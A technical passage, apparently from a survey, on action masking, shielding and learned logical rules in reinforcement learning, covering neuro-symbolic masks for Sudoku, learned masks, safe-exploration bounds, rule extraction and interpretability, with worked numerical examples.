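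The weights have to change with the picture, so a neural network that Han and colleagues call the gating function recomputes them in every state. The idea comes from supervised learning. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022), a network sets the parameters of one circuit, and multiplying that circuit by a second one removes all outputs that break the constraint.

### One label per step

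The circuit excludes impossible boards from the start, but the gating function has to learn which possible board the picture shows. Nobody labels the individual cells. After each action the agent receives a single label y, which is 1 if the boards before and after the action both satisfy the domain constraint, and 0 otherwise. The program compares this label with the probability it had given to the action's precondition,

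P(a | s) = Σ P(m | s), summed over all boards m on which the precondition of a is true

and trains the gating function to reduce the loss

−[ y log P(a | s) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(a | s)) ]

Suppose the agent writes a 1 in cell (1,1), and the circuit assigns a probability of 0.7 to boards with no 1 in the two neighbouring cells. The move breaks the rule, so y is 0 and the loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20. Training then shifts probability towards boards with a 1 in (1,2) or (2,1). The label doesn't show which cell has the 1, but on a larger board other moves can. On a 3 × 3 board, for example, a 1 in (1,2) forbids a 1 in (1,3), but a 1 in (2,1) does not.

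Han and colleagues suggest that the labels can come from annotated data or from a program that detects violations. In visual Sudoku this is easy, because the software that draws the picture has a record of the digits. A real system needs another way to detect violations, though that is still less work than labelling every proposition. The method also assumes that violations show up immediately. A driver who brakes too late for the cliff would get a label of 1 for that step, since the car is still on the road.

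### From the most likely board to the mask

To choose an action, the program takes the single most likely board m̂ and checks every precondition against it. The mask permits the actions whose preconditions are true on m̂, and the program rescales their probabilities so they add up to 1.

The agent learns with PPO, which adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

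Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and A estimates how much better the action was than expected. The clip limits how far one update can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 0.25 to 0.35 gives a ratio of 1.4, but the formula counts it as 1.2, so raising the probability further gains nothing. Both probabilities come from the masked policy, so the policy being updated matches the one that chose the actions. The gating function is a separate network and is fixed during each policy update, so the mask does not depend on the policy's parameters, as Huang and Ontañón's proof requires. Training updates the policy after every episode and the gating function after every 1,000 steps.

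Using only the most likely board discards information. Suppose the circuit gives a probability of 0.4 to a board with no 1 next to cell (1,1), 0.3 to a board with a 1 in (1,2), and 0.3 to one with a 1 in (2,1). Writing a 1 in (1,1) is then illegal with a probability of 0.6, but the mask allows it because it is legal on the most likely board. Yang and colleagues' shield would have multiplied the action's probability by 0.4.

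Errors that block legal moves may last longer than errors that allow illegal ones, because the agent gets no labels for the moves it is blocked from making. NSAM has no bypass for random actions like the one Brorholt and colleagues used. It has some protection, though, because several preconditions usually depend on the same cell, so labels from other moves can correct the reading of that cell.

### Results on sixteen tasks

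Han and colleagues tested NSAM on four sizes each of ordinary and visual Sudoku, on four graphs whose neighbouring nodes must have different colours, and on the N-Queens puzzle with 4, 6, 8 and 10 queens. In N-Queens the agent places queens on a chessboard one at a time so that none attacks another. The table shows the percentage of training episodes with at least one violation, for a selection of tasks:

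| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | KCAC | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku 2 × 2 | 14.9 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Sudoku 5 × 5 | 100 | 100 | 94.9 | 18.3 | 4.3 |
| 8 queens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 41.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 queens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 1.5 |
| Graph 4 | 100 | 100 | 85.4 | 11.2 | 0.2 |
| Visual Sudoku 2 × 2 | 60.0 | 25.0 | 32.2 | 16.1 | 6.1 |
| Visual Sudoku 5 × 5 | 100 | 100 | 88.5 | 53.7 | 2.5 |

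NSAM had the fewest violations in all sixteen tasks, and the highest or joint-highest final reward. With ten queens, it reached a reward of 1.0, while PPO reached −0.6. The violation measure is strict because an episode with one illegal move counts the same as an episode with ten. An agent whose moves were legal 90% of the time would break a rule in 65% of ten-move episodes.

The methods did not receive the same information. PPO and Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, received neither rules nor labels. PPO-Lagrangian and RC-PPO, another cost-based method, received the labels as costs of 1 per violation but had no preconditions. KCAC also uses PSDDs and received the domain constraints, but it is designed for actions that combine several choices, where the constraints define which combinations are valid. Yang and colleagues' PLPG normally relies on pretrained detectors, and the paper does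 not explain what supplied its facts here. Only NSAM had the propositions, preconditions, constraint and labels together.

The gap between NSAM and PPO therefore mostly measures the value of this extra information. PPO-Lagrangian is a more useful comparison because it had the same labels, and it too broke a rule in every episode of the harder tasks. The experiment has no agent with the same preconditions and the true facts, so it can't show how much performance NSAM loses by having to learn the facts.

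Han and colleagues ran two smaller tests to examine where the benefit comes from. In the first, they replaced the PSDD with an ordinary three-layer neural network. Learning became highly unstable, which they attribute to the network's inconsistent descriptions of the state. In the second, they trained NSAM and PPO-Lagrangian on a single illegal move. PPO-Lagrangian lowered the probability of only that move, while NSAM lowered the probabilities of four. On a 3 × 3 board, for example, a 1 in one cell rules out a 1 in four others, two in its row and two in its column. This generalisation saves many trials, but a single label can also lead the circuit to the wrong cell, making all four blocks mistakes.

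NSAM's violations were most frequent early in training, when the gating function had learned little, and then fell to nearly zero. The violation rate over a whole training run was never zero in any task. The circuit guarantees only that m̂ is a possible board, which may differ from the one in the picture. A violation rate of 1.5% is good for a puzzle, but it was measured on particular training runs and sets no limit on violations in later ones. The preconditions also depend only on the current board, so the mask doesn't stop the agent from filling a Sudoku in a way that leaves some cell without a legal number.

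### Correct masks from incorrect facts

Han and colleagues measured rewards and violations, which do not show whether the circuit identifies each cell correctly. The mask can be right even when the cells are misidentified. For example, on a 2 × 2 board where the preconditions cover only repeated numbers, every precondition that includes cell (1,2) also includes (2,1). A gating function that always swapped the two cells would still produce perfect masks, so no label would reveal the error.

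Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call such errors reasoning shortcuts. Their main example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because either fact leads to the same decision, a network trained only on correct decisions can report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian and still stop correctly. If a new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the same error can make the car hit a pedestrian.

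In one reinforcement learning example, an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. Both objects play the same role in the task, so the agent may learn their names the wrong way round. The mix-up does no harm in this task, but it can when the designer reuses the learned facts in others. Mislabelled facts can also do harm in a shield, because someone who reads its log or adds a rule about pedestrians will assume that the proposition means what its name suggests.

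The most direct remedy is to label the propositions themselves. A few labelled examples may be enough if examples of each proposition form clearly separate groups in the network's internal representation. Another option is to train several networks that fit the same data but are pushed to interpret the propositions differently. If their outputs still match for "green light" but differ for "pedestrian", the training data do not determine what "pedestrian" means, and a person can label those cases first.

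### Learning a mask without rules

If there are no preconditions to start from, the agent can learn from the environment's responses which actions to avoid. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, did this in the text game Zork, which answers impossible commands with messages such as "There are no trees to climb". One network learned Q-values, and a second learned to predict which commands the game would reject. The agent drops a command from its list when

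predicted rejection − uncertainty > ℓ

The rule errs on the side of keeping commands. With ℓ = 0.6, the value they used, it removes a command with a predicted rejection of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2, because the difference, 0.7, is above the threshold. If the uncertainty is 0.4, the difference is 0.5, so the command stays available and the agent may try it again.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that if the rejection signal is a linear function of the state's features, then with high probability the rule never removes a valid action. If the signal has no noise, the agent tries each invalid action only a finite number of times. If it has noise, that number grows logarithmically. Q-learning still converges to the correct values for the valid actions. In Zork, a neural network supplied the features, so the proof applies only approximately. With 1,227 possible commands, the agent scored 16 points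 out of 350, compared with 8.8 for an earlier agent that had about 500 commands.

Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, ask how cheaply an agent could learn a mask under ideal conditions. They have in mind problems where computing the mask beforehand costs too much. In civil engineering, for instance, checking whether one change to a design is permissible may take a long simulation. In their model, every state-action pair has a known list of d features x(s, a), and its validity depends on the score

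x(s, a) · u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d

where the weights u are unknown. A positive score means that the action is valid. An invalid action ends the episode with no further reward, but every attempt reveals the exact score, whether the action was valid or not. Because the answer has no noise, the agent never needs to repeat a known violation. Reboul and colleagues criticise the usual penalties for mixing this certain signal with random rewards.

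The agent keeps track of the version space, which is the set of all weights that fit the scores it has seen. Suppose there are two weights, and the agent knows at the start only that u₁² + u₂² is at most 1. It tries an action with features (1, 0) and sees a score of 0.6. Now u₁ must be 0.6 and u₂ must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. This settles some actions that the agent has never tried:

| Features | Possible scores | Status |
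|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.46 to 0.62 | certified valid |
| (−0.9, 0.1) | −0.62 to −0.46 | certified invalid |
| (0.2, 0.9) | −0.60 to 0.84 | uncertified |

Trying the third action would reveal u₂ and with it the whole mask.

### How much an unknown mask costs

Reboul and colleagues measure regret R(T), the expected reward that the agent misses over T episodes compared with the best valid policy. An episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so one bad episode adds at most H to the regret.

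Their first algorithm is optimistic. Before each episode, it assumes the most favourable mask in the version space and follows the best policy for that mask. Either this policy is as good as the true best one, or it leads to an uncertified action whose score adds a new independent equation for u. The agent therefore runs out of costly episodes after at most k of them, where k ≤ d is the number of independent directions among the features of the initially uncertified actions:

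R(T) ≤ H · min(T, k)

They also prove that for some problems no algorithm can guarantee less than

R(T) ≥ (H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

The worst-case loss eventually stops growing, at a level proportional to the number of unknown weights and the length of an episode. With H = 10, d = k = 21 and at least 21 episodes, the lower bound is 50 and the upper bound is 210. The lower bound comes from a problem where a room has d − 1 doors and only one is valid. With 20 doors, the agent fails 9.5 times on average before it finds the right one, and it loses the full 10 points each time, for an average total of 95.

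The optimistic algorithm can lose more reward than necessary when another test would risk less. In a second example, one door again leads straight to the best route, which is worth H. Some of the other doors lead into a corridor, and the rest are invalid. At the end of the corridor, the agent faces the same choice of doors, with the same features. With H = 10, it has collected 8 points by then, and the right door adds one more. A failed test there leaves it 2 points short of the best route, while a failed test at the start leaves it 10 points short.

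The optimistic algorithm nevertheless keeps testing doors at the start, because any untried door might be worth 10 and the corridor is worth at most 9. If nine invalid doors remain, it may lose up to 90 points on them. An agent that has found the corridor could test all nine there and lose 18 points.

Reboul and colleagues' second algorithm, λ-planning, makes this comparison explicitly. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the lowest price

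(best value under any mask still possible − reward collected before the test) / probability of reaching a test

where a test is an attempt at an uncertified action. In the example the price is (10 − 0)/1 = 10 at the start and (10 − 8)/1 = 2 at the end of the corridor, so the agent takes the corridor. The example is constructed to show the difference. In 1,000 random problems with ten states and five actions, the two algorithms did about equally well from scratch. λ-planning gained a clearer lead when both started with information about a similar mask, probably because it then had more certified actions with which to reach cheap tests.

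These bounds rest on strong assumptions. The score must be linear in features the agent knows in advance, and the agent must observe the score exactly. The main analysis also takes rewards and transitions as known, although Reboul and colleagues show that under further conditions the loss from learning the mask is simply added to the loss from learning the rest. The Sudoku labels are much less informative, because a yes or no gives only the sign of a score. One such answer rules out some values of the weights but doesn't determine any weight exactly, so the limit of k episodes with mistakes no longer follows. If every state-action pair has its own feature, a yes or no is enough, but k can then be as large as the number of pairs, and the bound guarantees little more than that the agent makes each mistake once.

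### Why learning a mask requires violations

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, also use a yes-or-no signal, which reports damage. They point out that a model-free learner cannot avoid unsafe events during training, since it has no other way to discover them. It can limit their number. In their simplest case, an agent chooses among machines and discards each one the first time it causes damage. The expected number of times it uses unsafe machines is at most

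Σ 1/μₐ

where μₐ is the probability that unsafe machine a causes damage in one use. With two unsafe machines at 0.5 and 0.01, the sum is 2 + 100 = 102. The agent suffers damage only twice, but it may go on using the second machine for a long time before the danger shows.

Delayed damage makes the search longer. For decisions in sequence, Castellano and colleagues mark a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state in which every action is already marked. This is the backward calculation of a safety game, carried out with observed transitions instead of a model. The expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe pairs is at most

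(L + 1) · (N/ρ) · log(N + 1)

where N is the number of state-action pairs, ρ is the smallest transition probability above zero and L is the longest delay before damage appears. With 400 pairs and ρ = 0.1, this comes to about 24,000 samples if damage is immediate and 144,000 if it can take five steps. Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose. It also assumes that the learner can sample any pair at will, which in practice usually means a simulator.

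An agent may never stop violating a safety limit on an action's average cost if each observation of the cost is noisy, because an action slightly above the limit is hard to distinguish from a permitted one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) prove that without a known safe action, the total violation over K episodes grows at least in proportion to √K in the worst case. Their algorithm achieves this rate by trying doubtful actions early, which benefits most later episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the total violation is ten times as large, so the average per episode falls to a tenth. Earlier methods could stay safe throughout training with high probability, but they assumed that the designer knows either a safe action for every state or a set of transitions that are all safe.

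The agent can avoid this if the labels come from somewhere else. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues got them from a simulator. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* trains a classifier on the known mask to replace the mask after training. In *Trial without Error* (2017), by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, a person provided the labels by watching an agent play Atari games for four hours and blocking every catastrophic action before it happened. A second program learned to imitate these decisions and then took over. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the agent learned its task without causing any. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would not scale to harder environments because a person would have to watch for too long to be feasible.

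## Learning readable rules from data

An agent can learn readable rules in much the same form as hand-written ones. In the Sudoku tasks, by contrast, the agent learned which facts were true but received its rules from a designer, and the Zork agent learned which commands to avoid but produced no readable rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* connects learned rules to shields, because operators who can understand and modify the rules can use them to design restrictions on the agent's actions. This works only if the printed rule matches what the agent does, and the match is often approximate.

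### One rule for every direction

The hand-written shield for Coin-Collector needed a copy of its rule for each direction. First-order logic replaces the copies with a variable. "For every direction x, if there is an exit to x, go x" covers all four directions, so an agent that learns something at a northern exit can use it at an eastern one.

The paper's learner, FOL-LNN, gets its facts from three sources. A parser picks out the exits and objects in the room description. The agent's history shows which directions it has visited and which one it came from. ConceptNet, a public network of word meanings, sorts the words into classes, such as directions for "east" and "west" and money for "coin". Each class has its own logical neural network, so the four directions share one.

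Each network has a layer of AND gates that take the facts as input and one OR gate that combines their outputs. Training resembles that of a deep Q-network. The agent stores its steps, draws small samples from them, and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss based on the rewards. The program also uses the reward to add new AND gates. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest output.

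After training on medium games, the network for directions contained this rule:

(found x AND NOT visited x AND NOT initial x) OR (found x AND all visited AND initial x) IMPLIES go x

"Initial x" means the agent came from x. The first half of the rule sends the agent into new rooms, and the second half turns it back at a dead end. The network for money learned "found x IMPLIES take x".

The paper prints the rule with "there exists a direction x", but it has to mean "for every direction x". Otherwise a single direction without an exit would satisfy the rule, because the left side would be false for that direction. The 26 inputs that the paper counts don't include "all visited". A network that handles one direction at a time cannot work it out from that direction's facts, so the designers probably supplied it.

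The agents trained on 50 games with the coin five steps away and then played 50 unseen games with the coin 5 to 25 steps away. The table shows their average rewards over five runs, where 1 means that the agent always finds the coin:

| Agent | Medium, after 100 rounds | Hard, after 100 rounds | Hard, after 2,000 rounds | Steps per hard game, after 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-DQN++ (reads the text) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 96.6 |
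| NLM-DQN (an earlier neuro-symbolic method) | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 64.0 |
| NN-DQN (plain network on the facts) | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 46.3 |
| LNN-NN-DQN (AND gates, then a plain network) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 47.4 |
| FOL-LNN | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 42.0 |

Adding AND gates in front of a plain network changed little. The large gain came with FOL-LNN, which removes the plain network and also shares one logical network among the four directions. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but sharing is the more likely cause, since every step then provides training data for all directions. After 2,000 rounds the plain network had almost caught up, so the rules mainly helped the agent learn in fewer rounds. They didn't add much computing time. With them, 3,000 rounds on medium games took about 2 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the plain network and 4 hours for the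 agent that reads the text.

### From weights to a printed rule

The program extracts a rule from the network by keeping the connections with high weights and dropping the rest. The dropped connections can still affect a gate's value. Suppose an AND gate has two inputs with a weight of 1 and two with a weight of 0.3, and β is 1. The printed rule includes only the first two. If those are true and one low-weight input is false, the gate's value is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If both low-weight inputs are false, it is 0.4.

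FOL-LNN counts a value as true if it is at least α and false if it is at most 1 − α. With α = 0.6, the gate is true in the first case and false in the second, although the printed rule is true in both. The paper prints its rules without the weights, so readers can't tell how much the program left out.

LOA, the web demonstration of these networks, displays the rules as a diagram. Rounded boxes hold the propositions from the room description, circles hold the logical operators, and rectangles hold the actions. True nodes are red and the others are white, so when the parser finds a northern exit, "found north" and "go north" both turn red. The demonstration recommends actions, and the user clicks one. Kimura and colleagues write that the diagram lets users easily understand the reason for an action, but they report no test with users. Two colours also can't show intermediate values such as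 0.7, where the diagram would be most useful for spotting a difference between the rule and the network.

### Rules from small tasks as advice for larger ones

Rules learned on an easy task can also help another agent with a harder one. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, in *Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add such rules to a deep Q-network and call the result SR-DQN. One of their test environments is DoorKey, a grid in which the agent must pick up a key, open the door of the same colour and reach a goal. The rules come from an agent that Hazra and De Raedt trained on a 5 × 5 grid with one key:

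```
pickup(X) :- key(X), samecolor(X, Y), door(Y), notcarrying.
open(X) :- key(Z), samecolor(X, Z), door(X), locked(X), carrying(Z).
goto(X) :- goal(X), unlocked.
```

Hazra and De Raedt's own tests in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave reason to expect these rules to transfer. The agent with rules scored 0.80 in training and 0.78 when the keys and doors varied. An ordinary neural network scored 0.90 in training but only 0.20 when they varied.

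SR-DQN uses the rules in two ways, one of which is to choose exploratory actions. Each action the rules recommend gets a weight of ρ, every other action gets 1 − ρ, and the program divides the weights by their sum to get probabilities. Veronese and colleagues set ρ, their confidence in the rules, to 0.8. If the rules recommend only one of DoorKey's five actions, that action has a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5, and each of the others has 0.125. If the rules recommend nothing, the agent chooses uniformly at random.

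When the agent exploits, the program multiplies each Q-value by

k = 1 + εw

where w is the action's weight and ε is the current exploration rate. Suppose the recommended action has a Q-value of 0.55 and another action has 0.7. Early in training, with ε = 0.8, the recommended action wins by 0.55 × 1.64 = 0.90 to 0.7 × 1.16 = 0.81. Later, with ε = 0.3, it loses by 0.68 to 0.74. (These figures use the weights before division by their sum. Dividing would weaken the advice.) Like Kimura and colleagues' guide, the multiplication backfires when Q-values are negative, but the rewards in these tasks never are.

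The exploration rate ε starts at 1 and falls linearly. In DoorKey it reaches 0.3 after 30% of the episodes, and in OfficeWorld, the second test environment, it reaches 0.05 after 10%. In DoorKey, ε stays at 0.3 for the rest of training, so the influence of the rules never fades out, though Veronese and colleagues describe it as fading while the network gains experience. The learning update is that of an ordinary deep Q-network, so the rules affect only which experience the agent collects.

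In OfficeWorld, an agent delivers items or patrols rooms. The rules come from two small tasks, fetching coffee and visiting rooms A and B. The harder tasks add mail to the delivery and room C to the patrol. The comparison includes a plain deep Q-network and one with a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through the sub-goals and gives extra reward for it. SR-DQN had the highest average return at the end of training in both tasks, and its return varied less between runs than the plain network's. The network with the reward machine learned more slowly and ended with a lower return.

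In DoorKey, all three methods solved an 8 × 8 grid with one key. With two or four keys, SR-DQN clearly did best. Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2026) reported in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, that SR-DQN's average return was more than twice that of the plain network. SR-DQN was also the only method with an acceptable return on 16 × 16 grids with one or two keys, but every method did badly there with four keys. Evaluating the rules increased training time by 1.3% to 5%.

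The evidence consists of curves from five runs per method. Veronese and colleagues tuned the plain network on the easy tasks and then kept those settings, which is a fair test of transfer. However, they chose the settings for the rules by trial. On the 8 × 8 grid with four keys, returns fell when ρ was 0.5 or less, when it was close to 1, and when ε dropped faster and further. Rescaling the Q-values accounted for most of the gain on that grid. Biased exploration alone gave a faster start but a smaller improvement.

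### What changes when rules only advise

The transferred OfficeWorld rules contain errors that a reader can spot. One rule recommends going to the office once the agent has coffee, with no mention of mail. Another recommends room B whenever the agent has visited A, even if it has already been to B and should now go to C. Neither error shows in the small tasks, because those end when the agent delivers the coffee or reaches B.

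If a shield allowed only recommended actions, the agent could not recover from either error. It would carry its coffee to the office without the mail, or keep heading for room B. SR-DQN can learn to ignore the bad recommendations because every action keeps some probability and the Q-values can outweigh the rules. Its good results in these two tasks are direct evidence that it tolerates incomplete rules, but none of the experiments tests rules that are wrong from the start.

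*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) applies the same idea to PPO. One variant multiplies the probability of each recommended action by a factor that starts at 2 or less and falls to 1, then rescales all the probabilities. With four keys on the 16 × 16 grid, where SR-DQN had failed, this variant came close to the best possible return, although it trained for 100 million steps. In the task with coffee and mail, it learned fastest but levelled off at a return of about 0.65. A second variant, which puts the rules into the loss, started more slowly but ended with a higher return.

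In a third environment, the agent had to touch coloured balls in the right order, and the rules covered only one of up to three colour sequences. The first variant still did best on the harder versions. The second did worse than plain PPO on the version with two sequences, so even soft advice can hinder exploration.

Murari and colleagues remark that full confidence in the rules would amount to shielding and leave the agent's search incomplete. This is a fair objection to turning recommendations into a whitelist, but it is weaker against a prohibition, which removes one bad action and leaves the rest.

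Advice alone can't keep the agent out of danger. In OfficeWorld, stepping on a decoration ends the episode in failure. The rules don't recommend moving towards one, but they don't forbid it either. If they recommend one of the four directions and a decoration lies in another, an exploring agent steps on it with probability 0.2/(0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = 0.14. A shield with the rule "decoration ahead IMPLIES NOT forward" would reduce this to zero, using a fact the program already computes.

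A less obvious danger in DoorKey is that picking up the wrong key probably makes the door impossible to open, because the agent's five actions do not include putting a key down. The rules recommend the right key but do not stop the agent from taking another. It would make sense here to prohibit the few actions that cannot be undone and use soft recommendations for the rest.

### How much the text of a rule reveals

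A readable rule helps only if its propositions mean what their names suggest. The learned rule for Coin-Collector depends on the meaning of "initial x", which could be the direction from which the agent first entered the room or the one from which it came most recently. Both meanings work in Coin-Collector.

The two meanings differ in a dead end two rooms deep, where the hand-written ban also failed. When the agent comes back from the far room to the middle one, it heads out towards the junction under the first meaning, but under the second it returns to the far room and walks between the two rooms forever. The paper defines the fact as "which direction the agent comes from initially", which fits the first meaning better, but only the program code could confirm which was used.

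These facts have names because people prepared them. Veronese and colleagues likewise assume that the designer supplies the propositions and the program that computes them. When a neural network produces the propositions, they have no meaningful names. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) trained an agent to walk down a corridor with three doors. An encoder network turned the agent's 3 × 3 view into propositions with labels such as a_3 and a_5, and a layer of AND gates and a layer of OR gates turned these into actions. In one resulting program, the agent operates a door if a_3 is true. This rule is simple, but a reader can't check it without finding out what a_3 stands for.

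Another program searches for a definition of each label in terms of the raw view. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, note that this search may fail. If it does, the readable part depends on a network that nobody can read, as with the learned facts in Sudoku.

### What thresholding does to behaviour

*Neural DNF-MT* also measures how a trained network's performance changes when it is converted into rules. The conversion rounds weights to −6, 0 or 6, so that each connection counts either fully or not at all. It rounds only the AND gates' weights when the rules give each action a probability, and also the OR gates' weights when the rules name a single action. In Blackjack, where the extracted rules gave probabilities, the network won 42.2% of its games and the rules won 40.8%. The network disagreed with a reference strategy in 21%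 of situations, and the rules in 28%. In a taxi game, the converted agents could not finish within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions.

The door corridor, where the conversion rounded both kinds of gate, went better. The network learned the task in 26 of 32 runs, and in 25 of those the extracted rules finished in the minimum number of steps. In the remaining run, the rules recommended two actions at once. The network had scored one of those actions by adding up three conditions, with 1 for true and −1 for false:

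1.29 × (−0.51) + 0.76 × 0.92 + 4.33 × (−0.78) + 2.05 = −1.3

A negative score means "don't take this action". The one condition in favour had the smallest weight. After the conversion, all three conditions counted equally:

6 × (−1) + 6 × 1 + 6 × (−1) + 12 = 6

The score is now positive, so the rules recommend an action that the network had rejected. In a shield, the same error could permit a forbidden action or block the only safe one.

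Baugh, Perreault and colleagues found a way to avoid many of these errors. In their example, an AND gate has two important conditions with a weight of 6 each and three minor ones with a weight of 2 each. The gate is true if both important conditions and at least two of the minor ones hold. Rounding the weights gives a single rule that requires all five conditions, which is too strict. Their method produces three rules, one for each pair of minor conditions, which together match the gate exactly.

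The method was tested on ten classification tasks, none of which involved reinforcement learning. When the task was to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, rounding lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by 0.316, while splitting the gates lowered it by only 0.029. Splitting lowered the score less than rounding did in nine of the ten tasks. However, it produces a longer list of rules, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a gate.

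The weights attached to rules can matter more than the rules themselves. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, found that random rules with learned weights classified data more accurately than every published differentiable rule learner they tested. When decisions depend this heavily on the weights, a list of the rules without them explains little.

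In SR-DQN, the Q-network chooses the action, and the rules only influence its choice. Reading the rules therefore shows only what advice the agent received. The trained policy is as hard to read as any other neural network, although Veronese and colleagues write that their method improves interpretability and trustworthiness. The case for interpretability is stronger for FOL-LNN, because its logical network chooses the action itself. The printed rule therefore describes how the action is chosen, except for whatever the program drops when printing it.

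### Errors that people found by reading

Developers have used readable policies to find and correct agents' mistakes. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) converted the policy of an agent that plays the video game Pong into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on quantities such as the distance between two objects. The tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their positions had a correlation above 99%.

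To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible. The scores of the agent and an ordinary deep network both dropped to the level of random play. Heat maps for the ordinary network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal this weakness. Once the developers removed the opponent from the list of objects, the agent could play both versions of the game. The tests used nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, so the developers did not have to rely on an unreadable detector.

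Another correction involved logical rules like those in a shield. *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that learned a rule to take any object it found in a container. A person changed the rule so that the agent takes only objects that ConceptNet lists as belonging somewhere else. After this one change, the agent solved hard games unlike those it had trained on, in close to the minimum number of steps. The example comes from one training run.

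Baugh, Dickens and Russo changed the end of the door corridor so that the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking into it. They then rewrote a few rules by hand and loaded them back into the network. The agent finished in the minimum number of steps without retraining, while an ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed. To rewrite the rules, they had to work out which of the unnamed propositions to use.

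In all three cases the people reading the rules appear to have been the researchers, who knew both the method and the game. No published study appears to have tested whether people outside a development team can find an error in learned logical rules. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gave outside users a debugging task in a simulated highway, but they queried the agent's behaviour and had no learned rules to read. *ReShap* (2026) asked outside participants to predict an agent's next action from a readable policy and to rate their trust in it, which does not show whether they would notice a mistake.

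## How much faster shielded agents learn, and why

In the experiments below, when both shielded and unshielded agents eventually mastered a task, the shield reduced the steps needed by between a quarter and just under half. When most actions are invalid, the unshielded agent may learn nothing in the same time. In one case, only the shielded agent failed.

A shield can speed up learning because the agent wastes fewer trials, because the learner makes no updates on invalid actions, or because the rules contain information about how to reach the goal. Most experiments mix these causes, but some partly separate them.

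### Fewer wasted trials

Huang and Ontañón provided early evidence by comparing masks with penalties in their small strategy game. A worker earns 1 point for collecting a resource and 1 for delivering it to the base, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. Each command has eight parts, including the unit, the type of action and the direction. The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so masked agents could still issue some invalid commands. The unmasked agents lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, and a return of 40 counted as solving the task.

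| Map | Return, best penalty | Return, mask | Return, naive mask | Steps to solve, mask | Steps to solve, naive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 43,000 | 59,000 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 56,000 | 70,000 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 57,000 | 153,000 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 92,000 | 246,000 |

On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 also reached 40, but they needed 72,000 steps instead of 43,000. On the larger maps, none of the penalties produced an average return above 1. The masked agents needed about twice as many steps on the largest map as on the smallest, although it has 36 times as many cells.

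Huang and Ontañón write that penalised agents sometimes struggle to find even the first reward, but their figures show that this delay was not the main obstacle. On the largest map, masked agents found a first reward after about 350 steps. Unmasked agents took 7,000 to 9,600 steps, but still had 98% of their training time left. At the end of training, unmasked agents without a penalty chose an invalid unit in 198 of 200 steps. Those with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 made almost no such mistakes but still collected almost no reward. They had learned to follow the rules of the game but not to do the task, probably because they settled on the first harmless command they found.

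Naive masking, which leaves the mask out of the gradient, helps to separate the causes. The naively masked agents also wasted no trials on invalid units, and they far outperformed the penalised agents on the three larger maps, so most of the gain there comes from choosing among valid units. The correct gradient mattered too, since naive masking took 2.7 times as many steps as masking with the correct gradient on the largest map. The naive agents' policies also changed much more between updates, which Huang and Ontañón expect to cause trouble in harder tasks. On the smallest map, though, naive masking gave the highest return, because the agent learned to cross the map and fetch more resources. Each figure is an average over only four runs.

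### How updates suppress valid actions

Trying an invalid action wastes more than one step if the update also lowers that action's score in states where it is valid. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend", which is invalid everywhere else. Without a mask, failed attempts in the corridor can lower the score of "descend" at the staircase before the agent has ever reached it.

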